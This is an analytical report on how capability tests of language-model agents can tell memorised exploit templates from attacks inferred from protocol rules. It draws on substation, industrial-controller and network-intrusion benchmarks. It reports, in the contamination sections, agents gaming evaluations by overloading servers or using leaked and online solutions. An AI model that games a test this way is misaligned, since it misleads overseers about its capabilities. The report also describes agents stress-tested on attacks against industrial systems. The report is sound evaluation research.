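# Telling protocol understanding from memorised exploits in capability tests of language-model agents

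## What these tests measure and the terms they use

In a capability test of a language-model agent, testers give a language model a goal and some tools, let it work for a while, and then check whether it reached the goal. Security researchers run such tests to learn whether an agent can find and use flaws in software, including flaws in protocols, which are the rules separate parties follow when they deal with one another. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the agent caused an effect the system's designers meant to prevent.

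An agent's score alone doesn't show whether it recalled a known attack or worked the attack out. Suppose two agents each spend one deposit twice in the same payment protocol, and the test counts each run as one success. The first agent's training data included an account of this attack, and the agent recognised the setting and filled in the new details. The second agent, with no such account in its training data, sent messages, compared the replies and worked out that two parts of the system could hold different records of the same deposit.

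An agent succeeds by template retrieval when it recognises a situation and applies an exploit template, a remembered pattern of attack that it can reuse with new details. It succeeds by protocol inference when it works out from a protocol's rules or observed behaviour that an attack is possible. Many real runs probably mix the two. Both terms describe where an attack came from and don't settle the philosophical question of what understanding is.

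### Agents, protocols and flaws

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is the scaffold (many developers call it a "harness"). Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together, according to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The scaffold can strongly affect the results. In an experiment described in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of security benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 emulated computer networks with one scaffold and in 37 of 40 with another. In the more successful scaffold, the model planned broad moves, and helpers turned each move into commands for existing attack tools. Some of the attack knowledge used in those 37 successes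 therefore came from outside the core model.

A protocol is a set of rules by which separate parties exchange messages or value. According to the *protocol* entry in Electropedia, an international technical vocabulary, such rules define the units of data that participants exchange and their meaning, format and order in time. In this report, the word also covers systems of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money by fixed rules.

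A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that someone could use to defeat a system's security. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, says in its glossary that flaws can be in a system's design, its implementation, or its operation and management. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, also says they can arise as early as the design phase. A system can therefore be open to attack even if every program in it follows its specification.

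For example, a firm has offices in New York and London, and a customer's refund form gives the deadline as 03/04. The New York office reads this as 4 March and the London office as 3 April. A customer who notices the mismatch can get a refund from London in mid-March, when New York would consider the deadline passed. Each office follows its own rules correctly, so an inspector who visited only one would miss the flaw, which is the mismatch between them. HTTP desynchronization is a published attack of this type. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two web servers in a chain disagreeing about where one request ends and the next begins.

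Reading the code of one component may not reveal a mismatch between components, so unpublished flaws of this kind seem well suited to testing inference. Once a researcher publishes a mismatch, the write-up can enter training data and supply a template, as with any other published flaw.

An exploit is a sequence of actions that uses a flaw in a system to cause an effect the system's designers meant to prevent. A named exploit is a known attack that the test designer gives to the agent by name, as a description or as a ready-made tool. Success with a named exploit is evidence that the agent can carry out an attack, but very little evidence that it could have found one.

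### The parts of a test

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) has 81 tasks set in digital substations, the computer-controlled installations that switch and protect power lines. Twenty-one of them involve a live system and clearly show the usual parts of such a test.

The *target* is the system under attack, here a simulated protection device that runs real industrial protocol software in an isolated container. The *task description* gives the agent the context and the goal, such as changing the position of a certain circuit breaker. The *tools* are functions for reading and writing values over the substation's protocols. The *budget* limits how much text the model may process and how long it may take. The *verifier* is the program or reviewer that decides whether the run succeeded. When the run ends, it checks the device's state through a separate channel. The *pass rate* is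 the fraction of runs that succeed.

Each part affects how much we can infer from a success about how the agent achieved it. *CyberGym*, one of the benchmarks in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, varies the task description across four settings. The first gives the agent only the source code, and the last adds a description of the flaw, a crash report and the official fix. An information level is a set amount of such help, and the designer changes the level while keeping the target the same.

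Tests set agents' budgets in units that are hard to compare. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allowed 200 tool calls on Linux tasks and 300 on Windows tasks. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 20 minutes and five dollars. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) allowed 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model thinking plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley argue against limiting money or time, because a cost limit penalises models whose providers charge more and a time limit penalises models whose providers are slow on the day of the test.

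A tight budget should favour recall, because remembering an attack takes fewer steps than probing an unfamiliar system. But there is little evidence that budgets decide many results. When Yang and colleagues gave agents more time and money on difficult tasks, only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, though 21 of the 160 were blocked.

Verifiers in this field mostly ignore what the agent says about itself. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports "Your flight has been booked". The message doesn't prove that the reservation exists, so the test should check the database. Jang and colleagues apply the same principle to kernels, the privileged cores of operating systems. Their verifier checks for one specific effect and doesn't accept a crash or an unsupported claim instead. Such checks establish that the effect occurred, but not how the agent thought of it. They weren't meant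 to establish the latter, because exploitation is open-ended and most benchmarks therefore grade the outcome and let the agent choose the method.

An agent occasionally succeeds through neither recall of the intended attack nor inference. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman reviewed old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. In at least 4.8 per cent of the logs from one benchmark of known web flaws, an agent succeeded by taking the server down with a generic overload, without using the flaw the task was about. They found these cases by reading transcripts. A transcript, or trajectory, is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run.

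An agent's results vary from run to run. To calculate pass rates, let *p* be the chance that a single run succeeds, and assume that runs are independent.

- pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt per task, and equals *p*.
- pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@3 is about 98 per cent and pass^3 about 42 per cent. The choice of measure also matters with real agents. Jang and colleagues ran one agent five more times on their 25 Linux tasks, giving it a working example that triggers the flaw. It solved 40.8 per cent of the tasks in an average run, and 21 of the 25, or 84 per cent, at least once. A report could honestly give either figure as the agent's result. Neither figure shows whether the agent relied on recall, because an agent can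 succeed by trying remembered attacks until one fits or by testing its own hypotheses until one is right.

### Two meanings of "primitive"

Papers on these tests use the word "primitive" for two things, one at the start of a run and the other at the end. Keppler and colleagues use "protocol-native primitives" to mean the functions their agents could call, such as reading or writing one value. A plainer name is "basic operation", meaning a single low-level action that the designer offers to the agent as one of its tools. An honest participant in the protocol might use it routinely.

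Jang and colleagues, like Lee and Brumley, use "primitive" to mean an exploitation primitive, a partial power over the target that the agent has to build on the way to a full exploit. Reading memory that should be inaccessible is an exploitation primitive, while reading a value through a function that the designer supplied is a basic operation. In Jang and colleagues' tests, agents often reached a crash but failed to turn it into a primitive, so building a primitive in this sense is most of the agent's work.

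A sentence such as "the agent had access to primitives" can therefore describe a test that gave the agent very little help or one in which the hard part was already done. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* also calls the four components of a test "primitives". Readers need to check whether the agent was given the primitives at the start or had to obtain them itself.

### Contamination and run-time leakage

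Contamination is the presence of test material, or its solutions, in a model's training data. Run-time leakage is access to the answer during the test, for example through the web or stored records. These terms are not settled either. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* uses "solution contamination" for run-time leakage and distinguishes it from contamination of training data.

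Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent proves it has broken in by finding a hidden string. Many of the puzzles have public walkthroughs. CAISI's reviewers found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle using material from the web, and one in which o3 did. In another case, agents found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, so a test can leak its answers even without internet access.

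Estimates of how much leakage affects results differ widely. Hamin and Edelman found successes through leakage in at least 0.3 per cent of the Cybench logs. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website hosting many benchmarks. Neither figure is a general rate, because they measure different things on different tests and the first is a lower bound.

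The remedies also differ, and a test designer has to use both. Cutting the agent off from the web doesn't affect what the model learned in training. Choosing tasks newer than the training cutoff, the stated end date of the model's training data, deals with contamination, but the solutions may be online by the day of the test.

Even a test free of both problems does not isolate inference, because an agent can apply a known pattern to a flaw that appears nowhere in its training data, which is still template retrieval. Lee and Brumley used published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, and their verifier changed its secret values every round, so a copied answer with fixed addresses earned nothing. They saw agents draw on "technique-level recall", meaning patterns for a whole class of bug, much like those a human specialist would have. They do not claim to have ruled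 out memorisation in every case.

### What the users of a score need to know

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. These readers usually want to know what the agent will do outside the benchmark, which is the question of external validity.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, and two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Estimating generalized accuracy from a benchmark works only if the benchmark's questions resemble the wider population.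 If an agent succeeds because it has read about the particular flaws in the benchmark, then flaws that nobody has written about are a different population, and a margin of error computed from the published ones does not cover them.

Recall predicts how well an agent will do on known flaws in familiar systems, while inference predicts how well it will do on new designs. A comparison by Yang and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. They tested agents on 20 real flaws in web applications and other software, first with the software's identity hidden and then with it restored. Agents found the flaw in 21.25 per cent of attempts when they could not recognise the software and in 40.83 per cent when they could. Remembered attacks may not account for all of that rise, because a product's name also brings back ordinary knowledge of how the product works, which would help someone find the flaw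 without remembering an attack. The 20 flaws were also a selected group, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

The higher score, measured with the names left in, still reflects a real risk. Many systems stay unpatched after a flaw becomes public, and an attacker usually knows what software they run. An agent that can only repeat published attacks can still do real harm there, so the owner of such a system has good reason to use the higher score. Someone about to release a new protocol should give more weight to the lower score, although it too is based on flaws that had already been found and published.

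## What would count as working an attack out from the protocol

Two agents can carry out the same attack, message for message, through entirely different processes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone does not determine the process that produces it. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

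Block imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long test. A large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types out the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it searches again using the longer exchange. The machine gives a sensible answer whatever the judge types, but only by looking it up. Block thought that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

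He also described a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant play isn't evidence that he is brilliant himself. An agent that replays a published exploit is in much the same position, since the researcher who found the attack did the clever part.

### Replies to Block

Some philosophers reply that the machine would be at least slightly intelligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the machine processes information, and that together with its behaviour might justify crediting it with some intelligence.

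Other critics object that the machine couldn't exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated that even if its memory filled the universe and was far denser than any real storage, the machine could pass a test of only about 37 seconds of ordinary conversation, or about 27 allowing for the time signals take to travel through the memory. A larger universe would barely help, because at Shieber's rate of speech each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

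In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque considers two books that could be used to add twenty ten-digit numbers. One lists the sum of every possible set and would need 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. The other is a pamphlet with a small table for adding single digits and instructions for working through the columns. Levesque argues that someone who memorised the pamphlet would really have learned to add. On this view, correct answers over a large enough range of questions are good evidence of a real procedure, because memorised answers would not fit in the available space.

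Block anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be logically possible. He also thought that a much smaller machine, with fewer stored conversations and some conversational tricks, might do as well as most people.

I find the argument from size convincing for long, open-ended tests, but it offers no protection to a fixed set of published tasks.

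Walkthroughs for all 40 Cybench puzzles would take up very little of a model's memory. Levesque accepts that trickery can succeed when a conversation is restricted enough. For example, someone who only repeats "I love the Yankees!" could pass for a fanatical baseball fan.

### From copying to principle

Language models are not simple lookup tables either. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, with a quarter of the possible games left out. When researchers tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, which a table of remembered sequences could not explain. Yetman thinks such results make the lookup-table view highly implausible in these cases, though they don't by themselves prove which process is at work. He also considers whether models retrieve approximate matches.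 For example, a translation program that compares words by their letter pairs could translate "kitty" correctly without having seen it, because "kitty" resembles "kitten". He replies that this is no real alternative, because the features such a program compares are plausibly learned representations.

Between copying and reasoning from scratch there is a scale. Take the firm whose New York and London offices read the date 03/04 differently, and suppose that a customer gets a late refund. The customer could have relied on any of these:

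- A copied solution: the customer read a post about this firm's refund form and did what it described.
- A recipe with new details: the post was about another firm, and the customer changed the dates and offices to fit this one.
- A pattern for a class of flaws: the customer knew that people in different countries read numerical dates differently, and looked for forms with such dates.
- A general principle: the customer knew only that two parties who interpret the same message separately may disagree, and found the date problem by comparing how the offices behaved.

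A customer who applies the recipe or the pattern is retrieving a template. A customer who starts from the principle has far more to infer, because the principle mentions neither dates nor refunds, but is still remembering something. It is therefore sensible to say that an agent has worked an attack out to the extent that it had to get the particulars from the protocol's rules or behaviour.

Human experts work at every point on this scale. An administrator checking whether a patch works may run a published exploit unchanged, while a researcher who has found one flaw may search other products for the same kind of mistake. Experts only occasionally discover a new class of flaw. Millière and Buckner (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024) note that many empiricist philosophers consider flexible copying of abstract patterns a possible basis for intelligence. Recall can also support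 reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), models did better at mathematics, science and coding when they could retrieve procedures from earlier solutions.

The same task can also fall at different points on the scale for different models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require real reasoning from the first model, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern. A designer therefore can't label a task "inference" without specifying the model.

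Training can move a model along the scale in either direction. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, that first memorised answers, then learned a general method and discarded them. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) proposes that a skill can also move from explicit reasoning into long-term memory, so that the model no longer needs to write out the steps. If so, an agent that produces an attack with little visible reasoning may be recalling a general method rather than a copied solution.

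Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which earlier results determine both the next step and when to stop. In a protocol test, this would mean choosing each message based on the previous replies. The definition rules out an agent that replays a fixed script. It is less useful for ruling out an agent that tries one remembered attack after another, since that agent also reacts to replies and stops when an attack works.

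### Construct validity

Protocol inference is what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats all language-model capabilities as constructs. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for claims about the construct.

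Whether a test is valid depends partly on the claim it is used to support. A benchmark of published flaws may be valid for claims about unpatched systems but not for claims about new protocols, even if its verifier is perfectly accurate.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts assessed these. Of the 445 articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

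These figures describe the wider field better than they describe current security tests. The articles date from 2024 or earlier, and the sample leaves out specialist venues and company benchmarks released without peer review. The experts' judgments were also somewhat noisy. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers who lack an agreed definition of an ability at least state what doesn't count, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They also recommend checking that a benchmark's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different ones (discriminant validity). A test of protocol inference would lack discriminant validity if it ranked agents in the same order as a quiz on published exploits. Discriminant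 validity could be hard to establish in practice, because a stronger model may well be better at both inferring protocols and recalling exploits.

### How much a success should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result supports one explanation over another:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under one explanation divided by its chance under the other. In this example, one explanation is that an agent relies on protocol inference for a certain kind of task, and the other is that it relies on template retrieval. All the numbers are invented.

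Suppose a tester initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The first task uses a famous flaw, and an agent of either kind would succeed 60 per cent of the time. When the agent succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 60/60, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The tester has learned that the agent can carry out the attack, but not how it does so.

On another task, no close template is available. An agent that relies on inference would succeed 40 per cent of the time, and one that relies on retrieval 10 per cent, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of inference. A tester who started at even odds would end at 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance of inference. A more sceptical tester who started at 1 to 4 would end at even odds.

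Making a task harder doesn't necessarily make success more informative. If the famous flaw became so difficult to use that agents that retrieve the attack and agents that infer it both succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, the ratio of their success rates would still be 1. A designer needs to reduce the chance of success through retrieval by more than the chance of success through inference. Rewriting a task while keeping its flaw is one way to attempt this.

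The tester also has to estimate the likelihoods, which is difficult without access to the training data. Suppose there is an even chance that the model has read a close account of the second flaw, and that retrieval would succeed 40 per cent of the time with such an account, as often as inference, and 10 per cent of the time without one. The overall chance of success through retrieval is then 25 per cent, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. The sceptical tester's odds of inference rise only from 1:4 to 1.6:4, a probability of about 29 per cent.

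Repeated successes are most informative when they come from different tasks. A single remembered template could explain ten successes on one task, so they do not justify multiplying by four ten times.

### Why failure is ambiguous

In the same invented example, an agent that relies on inference fails the second task 60 per cent of the time, and one that relies on retrieval fails it 90 per cent of the time. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, which changes even odds of inference to 2 to 3, or a 40 per cent chance. A success would change the odds much more.

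An agent's failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the flaw. It may work out that two parts of a protocol are inconsistent, then run out of budget, misuse a tool or refuse to continue. In some published tests, agents found the flaw but could not turn it into an exploit. Block distinguishes a capacity from a disposition, since a paralysed person may have the capacity to respond intelligently but no means of exercising it.

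Suppose two agents each pass 20 per cent of their runs (these numbers are invented too). The first understands the flaw in 80 per cent of its runs but can carry out the attack in only a quarter of those. The second understands the flaw in 20 per cent of its runs and carries out the attack in all of those. Although their pass rates are the same, the first agent understands the flaw four times as often and might need only a better tool to overtake the second.

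Bean and colleagues warn about this kind of confusion in benchmarks generally. They found that 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks required answers in specific formats, which can themselves be difficult for models. They recommend testing skills like formatting separately and analysing errors to see whether failures come from lacking the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

A failure doesn't show that the agent lacked a relevant memory either. Nwadike and colleagues discuss the "reversal curse", in which a model can recall a fact when asked in one direction but not the other. An agent might likewise have read about an attack and fail to recognise an opportunity to use it. Poor results on an unfamiliar-looking task could therefore reflect a failure of recall as easily as a failure of inference.

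## Giving agents basic protocol operations instead of ready-made attacks

An agent may work out an attack and still fail because it formats a message wrongly. Good tools prevent such failures, but a tool can also contain part of the attack. A designer who wants to measure protocol inference has to avoid both problems.

Take again the payment protocol whose mismatched records let someone spend one deposit twice. A designer could give the agent any of these tools:

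- A command line, where the agent can run any program. The agent has to find or write software that speaks the protocol, format every message and interpret the raw replies, as well as find the mismatch between the records.
- Functions for making a deposit, spending it and reading a balance. Software handles the formatting, but the agent still has to find the mismatch and work out how to use it.
- A function that spends a deposit twice. The agent only has to choose a target.

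The functions in the second option are basic operations that don't suggest double spending, while the function in the third is a named exploit.

Tools with the attack built in are useful in professional security testing. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes an agent that chooses among predefined attack actions. The commands are already written, and the agent fills in details such as the target. This reduces errors and so helps testers break in reliably, but it makes such tools unsuitable for measuring an agent's ability to infer an attack.

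The tools also must not reveal what the task description leaves out. Miao and colleagues give agents limited outside access to a running protocol system, and at the least informative level they state only the effect they want, without naming the attack. This would achieve little if a tool were named after the attack.

### CritBench and single protocol operations

Keppler and colleagues used CritBench, the set of 81 electrical-substation tasks, to directly compare agents with and without protocol-specific functions. The agent answers questions about configuration files in 30 tasks, answers questions about recorded network traffic in another 30, and acts on a live simulated device in the remaining 21. The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

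Without the special functions, agents worked almost entirely through a command line. With them, agents could read or write a value on the device, or analyse a traffic recording, by calling a function that returned a structured reply. Pooled success rose from 58.1 to 77.8 per cent. (The five models' separate scores average about 65 and 83 per cent, so the pooled figures probably give some models or tasks more weight than others. The size of the gain is similar either way.)

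Most of the improvement came from the live tasks. Averaged over the five models, scores rose by about 38 percentage points there, compared with 15 on configuration files and 7 on recorded traffic. The live-task results were:

| Model | Without protocol functions | With protocol functions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 56.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 51.4 |
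| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 17.3 |

The functions also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, beat Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 without the functions but came last with them. Some of its lead without them may be luck, since there were only 21 live tasks. But the reversal suggests that the two conditions test somewhat different abilities, so results from only one condition could mislead a reader about which model handles these protocols better.

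Keppler and colleagues conclude that the models knew the standard's terminology but struggled to reason through several steps and track a live system's state without the special tools. For example, agents tried to change read-only values, and some repeated the same actions when a tool failed silently.

The size of the gains makes me doubt that state tracking was the main obstacle, at least for the strongest model. An agent given functions that each read or write one value must still remember earlier steps and decide what to do next, so an agent that couldn't keep track of the device should have kept failing. But GPT-5.1 solved nearly everything. Much of the apparent trouble with the system's state may have come from the interface, although structured replies probably also made the state easier to follow.

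CritBench's live tasks also require the agent to infer less than the double-spending example does. In some of them, the agent has to open a circuit breaker, and the simulated device accepts commands to do that in normal operation. Once the agent has found the right value and knows how to write to it, it can cause the harmful effect with a single basic operation. Finding the value takes some understanding of how the device organises its data, but the agent doesn't have to discover that two legitimate operations conflict.

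### Less clerical work, or a hint?

CritBench's result has two possible explanations. The functions may have removed clerical obstacles, so agents could carry out plans they already had, or the names and structure of the functions may have hinted at the answer.

Keppler and colleagues favour the first explanation. They report that the functions reduced failures caused by guessing at commands. But agents received a short list of functions chosen for the type of task, which narrows down what to try. Some functions inject messages into the substation's network, so an agent given them can infer that forging messages is possible. The published example of instructions for a live task also directs the agent to the read and write functions. CritBench has no condition in which the functions work as usual but their names and descriptions are hidden, so its results can't show how much each explanation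 contributes.

Clerical failures are common. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 transcripts of failed runs by five systems for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to gaps in tools or knowledge. In these cases, the agent typically described a correct approach and then issued a malformed command. The other 58 per cent persisted even with adequate tools, for reasons such as agents forgetting what they had found or committing too early to one line of attack.

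When Deng and colleagues gave one system the missing tool documentation, its success rate on 104 web tasks rose from 27 to 38 per cent. This supports the view that some failures came from not knowing how to use the tools, but not decisively, since an agent can also learn from an attack tool's documentation which attacks to consider.

A study from outside security has the control that CritBench lacks. Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, asked agents to fix Android apps that would no longer build, meaning that the source code could not be turned into a working program. They compared a general command line with three special tools for building the app and changing its settings. The tools were simple wrappers around shell commands and returned the same output, so any benefit could not come from tidier replies. On 184 build errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro had these success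 rates:

- 54.3 per cent with the command line
- 58.9 per cent with the command line and written instructions for the relevant commands
- 74.0 per cent with the special tools
- 73.5 per cent with the tools' names replaced by generic labels
- 64.9 per cent with both the names and the key words in the descriptions hidden

The special tools raised success by 19.7 points, by coincidence the same as CritBench's pooled gain. With the tools' names and descriptions masked, the gain was 10.6 points. By this measure, the wording accounted for a little under half of the gain, and nearly all of that came from the descriptions.

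The remaining 10.6 points aren't purely clerical, because the choice of tools is a hint that masking can't remove. Even with meaningless labels, the agent had three tools that someone had chosen for this job, and it could learn what they did by trying them. The split could also be quite different for attacks, where a description such as "inject a message" might reveal more than "run the build" does.

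Other work suggests that names sometimes matter far more. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents can call functions in the right order, replacing function names with meaningless ones lowered scores on every dataset, slightly on one and severely on two. One possible reason names matter more here is that the benchmark covers more than 2,500 functions, whereas an agent with three special tools can try each of them.

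Masking can also introduce errors. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover what unfamiliar tools do, relabelled everything so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. When the new labels were pronounceable nonsense words, Claude Opus treated them as parts of a fantasy game and invented rules and objects that didn't exist. It still solved 24 of 40 episodes, sometimes by brute force. A lower score after masking may therefore mean that the original names contained hints, or that the new ones misled the model.

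The number of tools also affects how an agent performs. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared two versions of a penetration-testing agent, one with 115 tools and one with 30. The version with 115 routinely neglected relevant tools, while the version with 30 tended to replace missing functions with its own code, which was less reliable. A longer list reveals less about the answer, but an agent that overlooks the right tool may seem not to have thought of the approach.

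### Incalmo and high-level tasks

Some designers deliberately give agents higher-level tools. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, built the scaffold that let Claude Sonnet 4 succeed on 37 of 40 emulated networks, up from 3 with a command line. They wanted to automate exercises in which a company's security team attacks its own network, and they restricted the system to known flaws.

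Incalmo offers the model five high-level tasks:

- scanning a network
- moving to another machine
- gaining higher privileges on a machine
- looking for useful information
- copying data out

The model selects a task and where to carry it out, and ordinary software does the rest. If the task is to move to another machine, the software looks for a known flaw on that machine, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. The model can also query one service that records what the attack has discovered and another that returns possible routes through the network.

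The model still has to choose which machines to attack, recognise dead ends and use what it finds on one machine to reach the next. But it doesn't have to know how any exploit works or devise one itself. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the project, says some of the tooling was also built with these test scenarios in mind.

Scores depended more on the scaffold than on the size of the model. On a subset of ten networks, small models using Incalmo captured at least one critical asset in nine, while larger models using a command line did so in two. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the software for all five tasks, it failed on all three networks tested. When it replaced the software for only one task, whether it succeeded on all three networks depended on the task.

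Singer and colleagues also tried replacing the high-level tasks with 19 predefined low-level ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular known flaw. Ten models tried this version on ten networks, and none succeeded on any of them. In CritBench, by contrast, low-level functions were enough for GPT-5.1 to solve almost every live task.

The most likely explanation for the failure is the length of the tasks. Capturing the assets in these networks took between 5 and 104 high-level steps, each of which could require several low-level ones, whereas GPT-5.1's median run in CritBench lasted 25 seconds. Transcripts from the command-line agent also suggest a problem with planning, since between 47 and 90 per cent of its commands, depending on the model, had nothing to do with a successful attack. Trouble writing commands can't fully explain the failure, because software still wrote them.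 A lack of attack knowledge can't either, because some of the 19 functions were ready-made exploits.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern. On web tasks that usually needed one to three steps, better tools fixed 68 per cent of failures. On a network that needed five to ten steps, 79 per cent of failures persisted regardless of the tools provided. Basic operations therefore seem most useful for testing inference when the attack is short, because in a long attack an agent can understand every flaw and still lose track of what to do next.

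### PLCBench: gaining access and sustaining an effect

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much less help. Its targets were programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run pumps, heaters and other machinery. The researchers connected four commercial controllers to simulated physical processes, such as linked water tanks, so that an agent could cause a dangerous condition without damaging equipment.

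Agents had a command line, Python, public software libraries for industrial protocols, the controller's network address, a description of the process, a physical goal and some feedback on the process. They were not told which protocol the controller used, which stored values controlled which part of the process, or how the controller's program worked. Once an agent had chosen and configured the right library, the library could format messages, but no function was adapted to the target.

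This puts PLCBench between a bare command line and CritBench's functions. The agent must first gain working access to the controller, then find the values that matter and keep the process in a dangerous state for 30 seconds while the controller's own program works against it. The verifier records several stages of the attack, much as other tests score exploitation primitives, and agents can't see these records.

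Five models each attempted every combination of four controllers and four processes three times, for 240 runs in all:

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Briefly caused an abnormal condition | 115 |
| Sustained the full effect | 75 |

Agents mostly failed at two points. In 98 runs they never read valid data, and in 62 they changed a relevant value but couldn't sustain the effect. The success rate of 31.3 per cent does not distinguish between these two failures. GPT 5.5 accounted for 38 of the 75 successes.

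Access depended heavily on the controller. On two of the four, agents read valid data in 118 of 120 runs. On the third, they found the service every time but read data in only 12 of 60 runs, and on the fourth they found the service in only 12. The models' training data may have included more about the first two controllers' protocols, in which case the early stages partly test recall of technical documentation. But each protocol appeared on only one controller, so Zhou and colleagues can't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the device or its software.

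They also ran 60 attempts on a software controller that used the same protocol for every process. Agents changed a relevant value in all 60, compared with 137 of 240 attempts on the real controllers. Of the attempts that got that far, 50.0 per cent sustained the effect on the software controller and 54.7 per cent did on the real ones. Easier access helped agents change a value but did not make them better at controlling the process.

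The small difference between those two figures may come from the mix of models. GPT 5.5 was unusually good at both stages, so it made up 40 of the 137 runs that reached the second stage on real controllers, but only a fifth of the runs on the software controller. If its results were also weighted at a fifth on the real controllers, the rate there would be about 49.5 per cent.

In 90 matched pairs of runs, adding measurements of the process barely changed access. But among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that sustained the effect rose from 44.2 to 64.0 per cent. Some agents that had failed to control the process may have had too little evidence, in which case we can infer little from their failures about how well they could reason from it.

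PLCBench gives better evidence than Incalmo of agents working something out, because its designers hid how the controller's values relate to the process. An agent couldn't have read about this relationship in a published account of the same set-up, so it had to discover it by experiment. However, the instructions recommended making small, controlled changes and checking the result, so part of the experimental method came from the designers.

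The agents discovered how a particular machine behaved. The controllers accepted changes to their values by design, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim to have found new flaws in them. They also point out that a change to a relevant value, as recorded by their verifier, doesn't show that the agent understood what the value did.

### What a choice of tools can show

A test with tools that are too low-level largely measures knowledge of command syntax, while tools that are too high-level supply the plan of attack. Basic protocol operations reduce both problems, but they mainly help by making failures more informative. They do much less to show where a successful idea came from, because an agent that remembers an attack also benefits from not having to format messages.

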